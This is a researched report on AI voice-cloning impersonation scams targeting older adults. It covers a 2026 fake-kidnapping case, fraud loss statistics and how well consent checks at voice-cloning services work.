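# Where to intervene against AI voice-cloning impersonation fraud targeting older adults

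## How does a voice-cloning scam work, and where can it be interrupted?

Voice cloning uses an AI model and a recording of a person to produce new speech that sounds like them. Film dubbers, game studios and people who need a synthetic voice to speak use it. Criminals use it for impersonation fraud, getting money by pretending to be someone the victim trusts, such as a relative, a bank or an official. When the caller poses as a relative in trouble, the fraud is usually called a family-emergency scam or grandparent scam (the FBI also uses "distress scam").

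A public warning from the FTC, the US consumer-protection agency, describes a typical call. A panicked caller who sounds exactly like the victim's grandson says he has wrecked the car, landed in jail, and needs money. The scammer needs only a voice-cloning program and a short clip of the grandson talking, perhaps from something he posted online.

A voice-cloning scam has six stages. The scammers obtain a recording of a person's voice, clone it and call the victim. The victim has to believe the call and send money, and the scammers then have to move the money where the victim cannot recover it.

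### One call in California

At 10:22 a.m. on 14 May 2026, Deborah Del Mastro of Martinez, California, answered a call from a number with a local area code and no name attached. *The Worst Day of My Life* (Del Mastro, 2026), her statement for the US Senate's Special Committee on Aging, describes the ordeal, which lasted five and a half hours.

A man on the phone told Del Mastro he had her daughter and asked whether the daughter had panic attacks. Then a crying voice came on, apologising to her mother, and Del Mastro had no doubt it was her daughter's. The man said that the daughter had seen a drug deal and that a Mexican cartel was holding her, and he demanded $20,000. Del Mastro mouthed "she's been kidnapped" to her husband and left the house, still on the call. The man had told her to keep her phone charged, because if they lost touch she would not see her daughter again.

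Del Mastro spent most of the remaining hours sending money. She sent $2,000 to Mexico from a Walmart by MoneyGram, a cash-transfer service. The caller wanted another $500, which she tried to send from a supermarket and then sent from a pharmacy. Her husband joined her after she locked her keys in the car, and he sent $1,700. About four hours in, the daughter's voice came on again briefly, sounding sad. A second, harsher man then took over and demanded another $2,000, but the callers settled for the $1,200 the couple had left. The couple sent $5,400 in total, all in a form that someone could quickly collect as cash. The caller made them stay silent inside the shops and keep the line open so that he could listen. At the end he said he had released the daughter at a store entrance. Del Mastro jumped out to look, found nobody, and called her daughter, who was at work.

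*Bay Area mom out thousands after scammers use AI* (Quigley, 2026) reported ten days later that police were investigating and that Del Mastro did not expect to recover the money.

An AI model probably produced the voice Del Mastro heard, but the headline of Good Morning America's *Woman loses thousands to scammer using suspected AI to mimic daughter's voice* (2026) is right to say "suspected". The evidence in her account is that she recognized a distressed voice that twice spoke a line or two. She is a Navy veteran who describes herself as "usually very good in a crisis", so there is no reason to think she is unusually easy to fool. But other parents have felt just as certain about voices that very probably belonged to an actor.

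### How cloning works

*A survey of AI-generated voices and their detection* (Sun, Yang and Lyu, 2026) explains that the usual voice-cloning system has three parts. An encoder reduces the sample recording to a speaker embedding, a list of numbers that captures what stays the same in a person's voice whatever words they are saying. Engineers train the encoder to recognise speakers, so that it learns to keep the identity and discard the words. A generator then turns typed text into a plan for the sound of the speech, using the embedding as an extra input that steers the output towards that one voice. Finally, a vocoder turns the plan into audible sound.

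The generator was trained on recordings of many other people, so it doesn't need retraining to imitate a new voice. A new embedding, which is a numerical representation of the voice, is enough, and it can be computed from a few seconds of audio. Some newer systems don't use an embedding. They split speech into discrete units, much as a language model splits text into word fragments, and continue from the sample in the same voice.

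Older voice-cloning techniques needed many recordings of the person being imitated. According to the *Qwen3-TTS Technical Report* (Qwen Team, 2026), Qwen3-TTS needs three seconds of audio. The model is open-weight, so anyone can download it and run it outside the developer's control. It can begin speaking within 97 milliseconds, fast enough for conversation. Siwei Lyu wrote in a January 2026 article published by the University at Buffalo that cloning has crossed an "indistinguishable threshold".

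These are best cases. Sun and colleagues note that noisy or very short samples can still degrade a clone, and that embeddings capture emotion poorly. Neither weakness would be much protection on a call like the one in Martinez, because a few sobbed words over the phone give the listener very little to check.

### An older fraud with a new part

The family-emergency scam worked for years without voice cloning. The FBI's first reports of it date to 2008, according to a bureau notice that appeared in East County Magazine's *The Grandparent Scam* (2012). In the notice's example, the scammer posed as a grandson under arrest abroad, asked for bail by wire, and begged the grandparent not to tell his parents.

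Two recent prosecutions show how much callers can steal using human voices. *Thirteen Individuals Charged for Operating Transnational Elder Fraud Scheme* (U.S. Attorney's Office, District of Massachusetts, 2025) describes call centres in the Dominican Republic that worked from scripts. An "opener" posed as a grandchild who had been in an accident, then a "closer" called as the grandchild's lawyer and asked for a sum of money. The call centre kept a running scoreboard of how much each person had brought in. Investigators identified more than 400 victims, with an average age of 84, and more than $5 million in losses. The average loss was roughly $12,500, more than twice what the Martinez couple lost.

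The other case involves call centres around Montreal that operated from 2021 to 2024 and reached victims in more than 40 US states. According to *Seven additional Canadian nationals charged* (IRS, 2026), the callers often told people that a "gag order" forbade them to tell anyone about the arrest. The charges in both cases are allegations, and neither announcement mentions a cloned voice.

Fake kidnapping calls also predate cheap voice cloning. On a podcast from AARP, the US association for older people, Kathie Gross recalled a call from around 2020 that began with a panicked "Mom?" She said she immediately heard her daughter's voice. A frightened parent imagines much of the likeness, so Del Mastro's certainty doesn't establish whether she heard a clone, and taking cloning tools away from criminals would not end the scam.

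Voice cloning might make the scam more successful. Paul Benda, speaking for the American Bankers Association, the US banks' lobby, argued that a clone can remove one of the main reasons a victim might question the call (Benda, 2026, *Testimony of Paul Benda*). Kimberly Hyun, a marketing researcher, told *Fortune* that people lower their defences when a voice's timbre resembles that of someone they know (Arshad, 2026, *Scammers used AI to clone her daughter's voice and fake a kidnapping*). Neither estimates how many more people pay as a result.

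### Relatives, banks and officials

A familiar voice matters only when the caller claims to be someone the victim knows. *Prepared Testimony of Matthew F. Ferraro* (2026), by a lawyer and former US homeland security official, separates "known-person impersonation" from calls in which the criminal poses as an authority figure. The earliest cloned-relative case Ferraro knows of dates from February 2020, when a Pennsylvania attorney nearly wired $9,000 in bail for an impostor posing as his son. He stopped only because his real son phoned him.

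Few people would recognise the voice of their bank's fraud department, so a caller posing as the bank relies on other ways to seem genuine. Benda lists some of the victim's account details, a supposed suspicious transaction, and the bank's real number on the screen. The caller then asks the victim to read out a security code or move the money to a "safe account". AI can supply a fluent voice and let one gang make many calls at once, but the scam works with any voice. Safeguards against copying a particular person's voice therefore don't stop it, and neither does a secret word shared within a family. Hanging up and ringing the number printed on the bank card does stop it. This matters because bank impersonation causes the highest losses of any impersonation scam, according to a July 2026 alert from the US telecoms regulator that Benda cites.

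### Who can act, and when

| Stage | In the Martinez call | Who can act | Main safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Getting a recording | Source unknown | The speaker, sites that host clips | Fewer public recordings |
| Cloning the voice | Suspected, tool unknown | Model developer, cloning service | Consent check, watermark |
| Placing the call | Local area code, no name | Phone company, handset maker | Number checks, blocking, detector |
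| Convincing the listener | Voice heard twice | The listener, the family | Code word, call-back |
| Getting the money sent | Four transfers, $5,400 | Bank, money-transfer firm, shop | Payment friction |
| Moving the money on | Cash pick-up in Mexico | Receiving firm, police | Freezing, tracing, arrest |

Nobody has much of a grip on the first stage. When three seconds of speech are enough, one public video will do.

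A developer can act on a large scale at the second stage. It can add a consent check, meant to confirm that the voice's owner has agreed, or a watermark, an inaudible signal that software can later recognise. Both work only if the criminal uses that developer's service. Open-weight models make displacement easy. Displacement is the movement of fraud to a tool, channel or payment route that a safeguard does not reach.

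Phone companies already vouch for numbers through a system called STIR/SHAKEN. The company where a call starts attaches a signed statement of how sure it is that the caller may use the displayed number, and companies further along can verify that the statement hasn't been altered. The system is weakest at the start, because the signature is valid even if the first company vouches for a false number. Benda cites an analysis, supported by his association, that found substantial volumes of spoofed calls carrying one of the two highest ratings. Handset makers could add a detector that estimates from the sound alone whether speech is synthetic.

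Families can interrupt the scam with a code word agreed in advance or with a call-back, which means hanging up and ringing the supposed caller on a number they already know. A call to the daughter ended the Martinez fraud, but only after the money had gone. The same call would have reached her at half past ten. Much of what the criminals demanded (stay on the line, don't talk) had the effect of preventing that call, as did the "gag order" in the Montreal case.

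At the fifth stage a firm can apply payment friction, meaning any warning, question, delay, limit or second approval between a payment order and its execution. Banks train staff to notice customers who seem to be taking instructions over the phone, but Benda says some criminals coach victims to lie about what a payment is for. In Martinez, the people best placed to ask about the payments were shop assistants and a money-transfer company.

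After that the money moves fast. The FBI lists wire transfers, cash mailed inside magazines, and couriers who collect from the victim's home. According to the Massachusetts charges, rideshare drivers carried packages of cash without knowing what was in them. Police can trace and arrest suspects, but slowly. The Montreal scheme allegedly ran until June 2024, and officers arrested these seven defendants in May 2026.

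Benda, a banking lobbyist with an interest in spreading responsibility, told the senators that "no participant has the complete picture". The Martinez case supports this. The phone company carried a long call, each shop served a customer sending cash abroad, and only the couple knew why.

### Payments the victim made, and payments they did not

An unauthorised payment is one that somebody else orders without the account holder's consent, for instance with a stolen card or after breaking into the account. An authorised payment is one the account holder orders, even if they were deceived into doing so. Del Mastro and her husband authorised all four of their payments.

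After a bank-impersonation call, a payment is normally unauthorised if the victim reads out a security code and the criminal logs in and empties the account. It is authorised if the victim moves the money to a "safe account" at the caller's request. British regulators call the second kind authorised push payment (APP) fraud when the money goes by bank transfer, and since October 2024 UK payment firms have had to refund most of its victims. US rules generally require banks to refund unauthorised electronic transfers but not those a customer was tricked into making.

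A thief using someone's account tends to leave traces the bank can detect, such as a new device or an odd location. A deceived customer uses their own phone and passes every identity check, so the bank has to judge whether the payment makes sense for that person. Scams involving cash are even harder to detect, because the bank sees only a withdrawal.

### Why older adults

In American fraud data, "older adult" usually means someone aged 60 or over, a group that ranges from full-time workers to the 84-year-olds in the Massachusetts case.

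Sources disagree on whether older adults fall for scams more often than younger people. Ferraro repeats a claim by the head of a charity for older internet users that older adults are five times more likely than younger people to lose money in a scam. A Gallup survey cited by Arshad found no difference in victimisation rates by age. The survey is the better evidence because it also includes people who never complained to anyone.

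A stronger reason for concern is that older people often have more savings to lose and, as Benda points out, less time and fewer chances of work to rebuild them. They are also more likely to have kept a landline, which smartphone call-screening software doesn't protect. Some develop memory loss or dementia, which makes a rushed decision on the phone much harder, though most people over 60 have neither. Reported losses in this group came to $7.7 billion in 2025, the committee's chairman said at the July hearing (IANS, 2026). Benda adds that some victims never report the fraud because they are ashamed or afraid their families will question whether they can still manage their own money.

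## How much fraud against older adults involves a cloned voice?

Nobody has measured this directly. The complaint data suggest that cloned voices account for between a tiny fraction of 1% and about 4% of the money older Americans lose to fraud. The range is wide because most victims never file a complaint, and those who do usually can't know whether the voice was cloned.

### The FBI's AI figures

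People aged 60 and over filed 201,266 complaints with the FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center in 2025 and reported losing $7.748 billion, 59% more than in 2024, according to the FBI's *2025 IC3 Annual Report*. The average loss was $38,500, pulled up by the 12,444 people who lost more than $100,000 each. Little of the money is recovered. The bureau's recovery team froze $32.9 million of the $65.4 million at stake in the older victims' cases it took up, Delozier reported for the trade site HousingWire.

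The FBI also published figures on "AI Related" complaints for the first time. Older adults filed 3,143 of these and reported losing $352 million. That is 1.6% of all their complaints and 4.5% of their reported losses.

The label applies to any complaint that "contains a reference to artificial intelligence". It would therefore include someone who lost money on a fake platform that promised AI stock-picking, even if the criminals used no AI, but miss someone who was fooled by a clone of their grandson's voice and never suspected it.

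Across all ages, investment fraud accounted for $632 million of the $893 million in AI-related losses, and nearly three-quarters of the $893 million had some link to cryptocurrency. Very little of the fraud the bureau describes resembles a phone call from a relative in trouble. Its examples include investment clubs that advertise with AI-generated videos and voices of celebrities, and scammers who use AI to hold thousands of different conversations at once.

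The bureau doesn't split older adults' AI-related losses by type of fraud, but their average AI-related loss was about $112,000. That is three times their average for all fraud and about twenty times what the Martinez couple lost, so investment fraud probably dominates among older victims too.

The table shows the AI label beside the main types of fraud that older adults reported. The bureau gives each complaint only one type, but a complaint counted under one of these types can also have the AI label.

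| Over-60s, 2025 | Complaints | Losses | Share of losses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Investment fraud | 16,926 | $3,519 million | 45% |
| Tech and customer support | 21,333 | $1,041 million | 13% |
| Confidence and romance | 10,188 | $584 million | 8% |
| Government impersonation | 8,628 | $413 million | 5% |
| Extortion | 9,111 | $54 million | 0.7% |
| AI-related, any type | 3,143 | $352 million | 4.5% |

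Tech-support scammers typically pose as a well-known software company and claim that the victim's computer or account is in danger. They and government impostors took $1.45 billion from older people, and neither scam requires copying anyone's voice. Older adults' losses to government impersonation nearly doubled in a year, from $208 million.

Victims of these scams seldom mention AI. Across all ages, AI-related cases made up about 0.9% of losses in both government impersonation and tech-support fraud. The share was 2% for confidence and romance fraud and 7% for investment fraud.

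Some victims of investment fraud surely don't realise how far AI was involved, but complaint totals can't show how many. The FBI argues that many don't, citing the gap between AI-related investment losses ($632 million) and all investment losses (over $8 billion). However, the gap would look the same if most investment scammers made no important use of AI.

### What does the $5 million for "distress scams" cover?

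A figure in the FBI's AI section that comes closer to answering the question is the more than $5 million that victims claimed to have lost to "distress scams" in 2025. This is the FBI's name for family-emergency scams, which it counts under confidence and romance fraud. The FBI gives the figure after putting confidence and romance losses "with a likely AI-nexus" at over $19 million for all ages and explaining that distress scammers use voice cloning to mimic a loved one.

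The text does not make clear whether the $5 million counts only cases involving AI. If it counts only cases where the victim mentioned AI, it is a minimum, since other victims will have heard clones without suspecting them. If it counts every distress scam, it is closer to a maximum, and even if every one of those callers had used a clone, the total would be less than 0.1% of what older adults reported losing.

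The AI-only reading looks more likely, because the sentence is in a section about AI and directly follows an AI-only figure. Under the other reading, the whole country would have reported losing about as much in a year as Massachusetts prosecutors accused a single network of call centres of taking in grandparent scams, which was more than $5 million. This isn't proof, because the network's total may span more than one year, and underreporting could also explain such a low national figure.

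Either way, the figure probably leaves out calls like the one Deborah Del Mastro received. The bureau's definition of extortion includes threats of physical harm, so an analyst could reasonably classify a fake kidnapping as extortion instead of confidence fraud. AI-related extortion came to $2.9 million across all ages, and that total includes threats that didn't involve a phone call.

### The FTC's complaint data

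The FTC runs a separate database, Consumer Sentinel, which collects complaints from police forces, companies and the public. The FTC's *Protecting Older Consumers 2024–2025* (2025) put older adults' reported fraud losses at $2.4 billion for 2024, up from about $600 million in 2020.

The agency published its next edition on 19 October 2026. About 123,000 older people reported losing money to fraud in 2025, and reported losses passed $3 billion (Rijo, 2026, *Older Americans lost $3 billion to fraud in 2025, FTC tells Congress*).

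The FTC total is well under half of the FBI's $7.7 billion for the same year and age group, partly because the FTC leaves most FBI complaints out of its age analysis, as the two agencies record age differently. Giving an age is also optional in FTC reports, and Rijo notes that only about 46% of the 2025 fraud reports included one. Adding the two totals would be wrong because some victims complain to both agencies and the FBI passes some of its complaints to the FTC.

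The FTC data don't identify which frauds used AI, but they do show how scammers first reached their victims. Among older adults who lost money in 2024 to a fraud that began with a phone call, 40% reported a business impostor, 23% a government impostor, and 15% a prize or lottery scam. All other phone fraud, including impostors posing as relatives, makes up the remaining 22%, or perhaps slightly more because the FTC puts some reports in more than one category. Among business impostors, those posing as banks cost victims the most.

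Adults over 80 reported losing money more often, and losing more in total, to scams that began with a phone call than to scams that began any other way. Among older adults as a whole, social media had overtaken the phone on both measures, but the typical loss was $2,210 by phone, compared with $650 through social media.

Older adults who paid a scammer posing as a friend or relative most often used gift cards. Large gift-card payments are awkward to make, so these scams probably account for a larger share of fraud victims than of the money lost. The Massachusetts victims, who handed over cash, lost far more.

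The data are also relevant to whether older people are easier to fool. Older adults reported losing money at a lower rate than younger adults, and about 74% of their fraud reports described no financial loss. Tech-support fraud was the big exception: older adults were five times as likely as younger people to report losing money to it. The "five times more likely" claim that Ferraro repeated may be a misstatement of this much narrower finding.

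### How much fraud goes unreported?

Complaints cover a small part of fraud. The FTC estimated that older adults lost between $10.1 billion and $81.5 billion to fraud in 2024, but they reported losing $2.4 billion. The estimate for 2025 is $13.3 billion to $119.5 billion.

The method starts from reporting rates. One researcher took the customer records from nine FTC fraud cases and checked which customers had complained about the company. In cases where the average loss was under $1,000, 2.0% had complained, compared with 6.7% in cases where it was higher.

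The FTC applied these rates to the losses that people of all ages reported for 2024, including some from FBI complaints. Reported losses under $1,000 came to $154 million, and dividing by 0.02 gives $7.7 billion. Reported losses of $1,000 or more came to $12.6 billion, and dividing by 0.067 gives about $188 billion. The sum is roughly $196 billion, and the FTC attributed $81.5 billion of it to older adults. It assumed that, among people with losses of similar size, those who left out their age were about as old as those who gave it.

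The lower estimate differs in one assumption, that everyone who lost $10,000 or more reported it. This reduces the national total from $196 billion to $31.3 billion and the figure for older adults to $10.1 billion.

The two totals imply that about $11.8 billion of the reported money came from losses of $10,000 or more. That amount stays the same if all such losses are reported, but rises to about $176 billion if the reporting rate is 6.7%. The whole gap between the two estimates therefore comes from a guess about how often people with large losses report them. The research offers little evidence on this because none of the nine cases had an average loss of $10,000 or more.

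Both ends of the range are hard to believe. Some people who lose $50,000 surely tell nobody, but it seems unlikely that fourteen out of fifteen people who lose their savings never contact any authority. The uncertainty matters more each year because very large losses now make up most of the reported total. In 2025, 6% of the older people who reported losing money lost $100,000 or more, and their losses made up 70% of the total, according to Inland News Today's *Reported fraud losses among older Americans hit $3 billion in 2025* (2026).

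Campaigners tend to quote high estimates. AARP's Kathy Stokes (2026) told Congress that the FTC had put the money stolen in 2024 at "more like $196 billion". The Consumer Federation of America's *Americans Lost an Estimated $148 Billion to Online Scams & Crimes* (2026) puts total losses at about 7.1 times the FBI's figure for 2025, and AI-enabled fraud at $6.3 billion. The AI figure is almost exactly the FBI's $893 million multiplied by the same 7.1, so it is not new evidence about AI, and AI's share of losses remains a little over 4%.

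### Why polls find so many more victims

Polls suggest that AI voice scams are much more common than FBI complaint counts do. The security company McAfee surveyed about 7,000 adults in seven countries in 2023, and a quarter said they had experienced an AI voice scam or knew somebody who had. One in ten said that a scammer had targeted them personally. The FBI counted 626 AI-related confidence and romance complaints in 2025, covering all ages and every kind of romance scam.

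Undercounting explains part of the gap. In an analysis of several FTC surveys of consumer fraud, only 4.8% of victims had complained to a government body or a Better Business Bureau, a private organisation that handles disputes with businesses. The surveys also picked up many small losses, which most people don't report to the FBI. In the 2017 survey, half of the victims who gave a figure had lost $100 or less.

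But undercounting alone can't explain the gap between 626 complaints and one adult in ten. A question about being targeted also counts people who hung up after two seconds and lost nothing. Asking whether respondents know a victim inflates the total further, because one victim with thirty friends can produce thirty positive answers. People also tend to remember striking events as more recent than they were, so some report scams that happened before the period the question covers.

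The biggest problem with asking people about AI voice scams is that respondents are guessing whether the caller used AI. News coverage of voice cloning makes them more likely to guess that the caller did, whether or not cloning has become more common. Families received impersonation calls in 2008, and a victim of the same kind of call today would have good reason to blame AI.

McAfee also sells protection against scams, so it benefits when the problem looks large. That is a reason to scrutinize its decision to combine personal experience and hearsay in one headline figure, though it doesn't make the numbers false. Gallup's finding on age is more reliable because people know whether they lost money, but not whether a voice was synthetic.

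### Why police can rarely settle the question

A listener's certainty is weak evidence, as Kathie Gross's call around 2020 shows. Experiments on recognising cloned voices also suggest that listeners are unreliable.

Police usually have no recording of the call to run through a detector. Few people record a call from what sounds like a sobbing child, and phone companies keep records of calls but not their audio. By the time an officer takes a statement, the only evidence of the voice is usually the victim's memory of a few words, spoken under stress and heard over a poor line.

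Investigators could still confirm that a voice was cloned if they found cloning software on a seized laptop or an account at a cloning service, or if the caller confessed. But many callers operate abroad, and prosecutors can prove fraud without knowing how a caller produced a voice.

The best-known confirmed case of voice cloning in the United States was an attempt to discourage voting, not to steal money. In January 2024, thousands of New Hampshire voters received a recorded call imitating President Biden's voice and urging them not to vote in the state's primary. Investigators had recordings because the same message went to so many people, and a political consultant admitted commissioning it. A family-emergency call goes to one person, and usually there is no recording and no one admits responsibility.

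### Putting bounds on the share

Without a direct count, the best option is to estimate the share under different stated assumptions. The estimates below cover scams in which the victim hears the cloned voice of someone they know, and they use the FBI's $7.748 billion as the total.

| Assumption | Loss to over-60s | Share |
|---|---|---|
| The FBI's $5 million for distress scams includes every loss to a cloned voice, and all the victims were over 60 | $5 million | 0.06% |
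| Every AI-related loss to confidence, romance and extortion scams involved a cloned voice and an older victim | $22 million | 0.3% |
| That $22 million is only a tenth of the real figure, because nine victims in ten never mentioned AI | $220 million | 3% |
| Every loss by an older adult to confidence, romance and extortion scams involved a cloned voice | $638 million | 8% |

A lower bound of $5 million is more sensible than zero, because voice cloning is cheap and easy and criminals have good reason to try it. Strictly, though, the lower bound is zero, because no complaint in the data comes with proof that a voice was cloned.

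The 8% figure is an upper limit on the share of reported losses that involved a cloned voice. The true share must be well below it, because the figure counts every online romance scam and every threat to publish someone's photographs as a cloned-voice call. The limit assumes that analysts filed cloned-voice complaints under the types it includes. Adding the FBI's "other" and "phishing/spoofing" categories, in case some were filed there, would raise it to 11%.

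The 3% figure is a generous guess. No data support the idea that nine in ten victims fail to mention AI, and the true proportion could be higher or lower. But $220 million would be about a third of the losses older people reported from romance, family and extortion scams combined, which already seems too high.

These are shares of *reported* losses. Victims of cloned voices might complain less often than other victims, which would make the true share higher. The FTC assumes that one in fifteen losses in the band that includes the Martinez couple's $5,400 reaches a complaint database, whereas its lower estimate assumes that every loss of $10,000 or more does. If the one-in-fifteen rate applied to the $22 million and all other losses were fully reported, the cloned-voice total would rise to about $330 million, or 4% of the enlarged total.

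The share would be about 30% if nine victims in ten fail to mention AI and only one loss in fifteen is reported. That would mean losses of $3.3 billion a year, or about 600,000 calls like the one in Martinez. This is very hard to believe given the FTC's breakdown of phone fraud, in which scammers posing as businesses, government agencies and prize-givers already account for most of the losses that begin with a call. There is also reason to expect victims of family-emergency scams to complain relatively often, because they tend to discover the fraud within hours, when they reach the real relative, while a victim of investment fraud may go on believing for months.

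The share would be higher if it included fake endorsements in cloned celebrity voices, which appear in the FBI's investment cases. If every AI-related loss by an older adult involved some kind of cloned voice, the reported share would be 4.5%. These endorsements are advertisements and videos, so a family code word would not help against them, but a cloning service that refuses to copy famous voices might.

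These figures limit what any safeguard against voice cloning can achieve. Coverage is the share of all losses that a safeguard could affect if it worked perfectly. For a tool that stops criminals from copying relatives' voices, coverage among older Americans is probably no more than a few percent and may be well under 1%. The actual benefit would be smaller, because some of those criminals would go back to using actors. Call-backs and payment friction have much higher coverage because they can also interrupt tech-support and government impersonation scams.

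All of this describes 2025. The open-weight model Qwen3-TTS was released in 2026, and the Martinez call happened in May of that year. The FBI has only one year of AI figures, so nobody can yet tell from its complaints whether the share is rising.

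## Do consent checks stop people cloning a voice without permission?

Consent checks stop some people from cloning a voice without permission, but they bind only the users of the services that run them, and a criminal can clone a voice without using a service. The checks also vary in strength. In March 2025 Consumer Reports, an American consumer organisation, tested six voice-cloning products, and four of them would copy a voice for anyone who ticked a box. Several large providers now ask for more.

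### What each check establishes

In the simplest check, the user ticks a box declaring that they have the right to copy the voice, and the service then copies it. The company can cite this declaration in a dispute, but it doesn't stop someone who is willing to lie.

A stronger check requires the voice's owner to speak. *Voice Cloning with Consent* (2025), a blog post from Hugging Face, a company that hosts open AI models, includes a working demonstration. A language model writes a new sentence of about 20 words that states consent and names the cloning model. The speaker reads it into a microphone, and cloning starts only if a software transcript of the recording matches the sentence. Because the sentence is new each time, an old recording is unlikely to contain it.

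In the demonstration, the model copies the voice from the consent recording itself, so the person who agrees has to be the person copied. Many services instead let the user upload a separate sample. They then need to check that both recordings are of the same person, or a user could read the consent statement and upload someone else's voice. Hugging Face acknowledges that even this comparison isn't foolproof, because synthetic speech might pass it. One service's check is therefore weaker when other services have none, since a fraudster could use one of them to fake the consent recording.

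At some companies, customers have to go through a member of staff to get a voice cloned. Respeecher, which works mainly for film and game studios, requires a signed agreement before it copies anyone's voice.

Blocklists refuse particular voices regardless of consent. ElevenLabs, one of the best-known cloning companies, says in *An update on our preparation for elections* that it blocks the voices of hundreds of politicians and celebrities. That might hinder fake celebrity endorsements, but it doesn't stop a scammer from cloning a grandson's voice, because his voice isn't on the list.

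Identity and payment records don't prevent a clone either. They make its maker easier to find afterwards, which might put some people off.

### Consumer Reports' test of six products

Consumer Reports' *Do These 6 AI Voice Cloning Companies Do Enough to Prevent Misuse?* covers Descript, ElevenLabs, Lovo, PlayHT, Resemble AI and Speechify. According to Gradient Flow's *The Rise of Voice Cloning*, the researchers tried to clone a colleague's voice with each product, using existing recordings. They noted what information and payment each company asked for, and whether it used any technical means to confirm that the speaker had consented. They also read the privacy policies and sent the companies questions, which some companies didn't answer.

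ElevenLabs, Speechify, PlayHT and Lovo asked users only to tick a box or make a similar declaration. Consumer Reports judged that these four had no meaningful barrier, because the products would have worked the same way if the speaker had refused.

Descript and Resemble AI did better. Descript required users to record a consent statement, though Consumer Reports noted that they could get round this with another tool. Resemble AI required a live recording for the first clone. The researchers got past that too, but IT Brew reports that they didn't find the resulting clone "compelling". This may be why some coverage counts five weak products instead of four. NBC Miami, for example, credited only Descript with a somewhat effective safeguard.

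Users could also easily stay anonymous. Speechify, Lovo, PlayHT and Descript required only a name and an email address to open an account, Claburn reported in The Register. Four of the six services made custom clones for free, according to Axios' *AI voice-cloning scams*.

The test was small, and Consumer Reports chose the products instead of sampling the market. It shows what a user could do, not what criminals were doing. Still, an earlier test had similar results. In June 2024, Proof News reporters tried eight tools for *AI Tools Make It Easy to Clone Someone’s Voice Without Consent* and found that most made little or no effort to confirm consent. Descript and Veed, a video-editing service, compared the user's speech with a set script, but the reporters got past both checks with help from a less strict service.

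Consumer Reports recommended that companies require a unique spoken consent statement, collect credit card details, verify who their customers are and watermark the output. It also recommended that they consider having staff supervise cloning and add "semantic guardrails", software that flags or blocks harmful scripts. These guardrails interest fraud investigators because they could flag a plea for bail money regardless of whose voice was used, though they could also flag a crime drama with the same lines. They work only on text, so they would miss a criminal who speaks and uses software to change the voice.

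### What the services ask for now

Speechify has been retested most closely. For the *Draft Complaint* (2026), the Consumer Federation of America and UCLA law students opened free and paid accounts and cloned the voices of a private individual and President Biden. The app told the user to read a script but never compared the recording with it, then showed the same kind of tick-box that Consumer Reports had found sixteen months earlier. The testers then had Speechify read out well-known scam scripts, including a grandchild's plea for bail, and it flagged none of them.

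The federation published the complaint on 27 July 2026. On 23 September, Speechify switched off declared consent in its API, the interface other companies' software uses to access the service, according to its *Migrating to verified voice-cloning consent*. The speaker must now read a single-use phrase. Speechify transcribes the recording, compares it with the phrase and with the voice being copied, and keeps it as evidence. Speechify gave customers less than the usual twelve months' notice because, it wrote, unchecked cloning is "a safety liability".

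The timing suggests that the complaint sped up the change, but Speechify doesn't mention the complaint. The announcement covers only the API, whereas the federation tested the consumer apps. Voices that customers cloned under the old rules still work.

ElevenLabs sells two kinds of clone. An instant clone takes seconds to make, and the company recommends one or two minutes of audio. A professional clone needs at least half an hour of audio and usually several hours of processing. The company's instructions in *Instant Voice Cloning* ask the user to confirm that they have "the right and consent" and then save the voice. According to Limebear's *Voice cloning API*, an article for ElevenLabs, the speaker must also record a specific statement for a professional clone.

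ElevenLabs' pages are inconsistent on this, since *Voice cloning* states that both kinds of clone include a spoken verification step. The instructions are probably the better guide, and the *Safety* page also mentions technical verification only for professional clones. If so, the weaker check applies to the quick copy made from a short clip, which is the product a scammer would want. ElevenLabs also collects contact and payment details, uses software and human reviewers to look for misuse, and refers criminal activity to the police.

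The large AI and cloud companies mostly ask for a spoken statement and restrict who can use voice cloning. OpenAI requires speakers to say a fixed sentence claiming ownership of the voice and consenting to its use, and Google Cloud's *Chirp 3* guide sets the same requirement. Microsoft has speakers state their name and the name of the company that will use the voice. xAI's *Custom Voices* describes no consent recording. Its programming interface, which is open only to enterprise customers, requires just an audio file. Other customers create voices in a web console, which may require more.

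| Service, late 2026 | Check on consent | Who can use it |
|---|---|---|
| ElevenLabs, instant clone | User's declaration | Paying customers |
| ElevenLabs, professional clone | Recorded statement | Higher-priced plans, own voice only |
| Speechify API | Single-use phrase, compared with the sample | Paying customers |
| OpenAI | Fixed sentence, compared with the sample | Eligible customers |
| Google Cloud | Fixed sentence | Customers granted access |
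| Microsoft | Statement naming speaker and company, compared with the sample | Approved customers |
| xAI | None described | US customers outside Illinois |

All of this comes from the companies' own documents. The Speechify case is a reason for caution about them, because the testers found that the script check displayed in its app did nothing.

### Open-weight models

A company cannot run consent checks on copies of its voice-cloning model that other people have downloaded. Anyone can download Qwen3-TTS, for example, and use it without an account or any connection to its developer. Hugging Face's consent gate is code placed in front of an open model, and whoever runs the model decides whether to include it. Criminals have no reason to include it, though an honest developer may add it to a public app.

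A licence that forbids impersonation doesn't help much, since it is just another declaration. A developer also can't recall copies of a released model. Coqui AI appeared to be shutting down when Proof News tested VoCloner, a free website whose tool Coqui had built. More than a year later, when there was hardly a company left to add a consent check, a commenter on Hugging Face's post described building a voice cloner with XTTS v2, one of Coqui's models.

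Running a model takes some technical skill, but one person with that skill can put the model behind a simple website for everyone else, as VoCloner's operators openly did.

### Which criminals would a check stop?

Grace Gedye, who wrote the Consumer Reports study, accepts that open-source software complicates matters but told The Register that it is still worth pushing American companies to do better. Her view has some merit, because many offenders are opportunists and each extra step deters a few of them. A spiteful acquaintance who wants to frighten someone's mother may well give up when asked for a live recording.

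Consent checks are less likely to stop organised fraud. ElevenLabs' instant cloning costs $6 a month, according to the software company Fora Soft, while the average victim of the call centres in the Massachusetts case lost roughly $12,500. Groups that can write scripts, hire couriers and keep a scoreboard can also find someone to install cloning software that has no consent checks.

When Proof News got past Veed's consent check, the company's co-founder Sabba Keynejad called the method unrealistic because someone who already has a clone from one tool has no reason to make another. That is a fair defence of Veed. But it also means that a strict service does little for victims while a lax one is easy to find, so the weakest checks on the market matter more than the average.

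There is little evidence about which tools offenders use. Biometric Update's *‘Hi mom, it’s me’* notes that reporting linked the audio in the fake Biden robocall, the best-known American case, to ElevenLabs. In early 2023, people used the same company's newly released tool to make celebrities appear to say vile things. Neither case involved impersonating a relative in trouble, and nobody has publicly identified the tool behind the Martinez call.

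A commercial service keeps logs that can reveal misuse, but a model on a private laptop leaves no record with anyone. These cases are therefore not evidence that offenders prefer commercial services.

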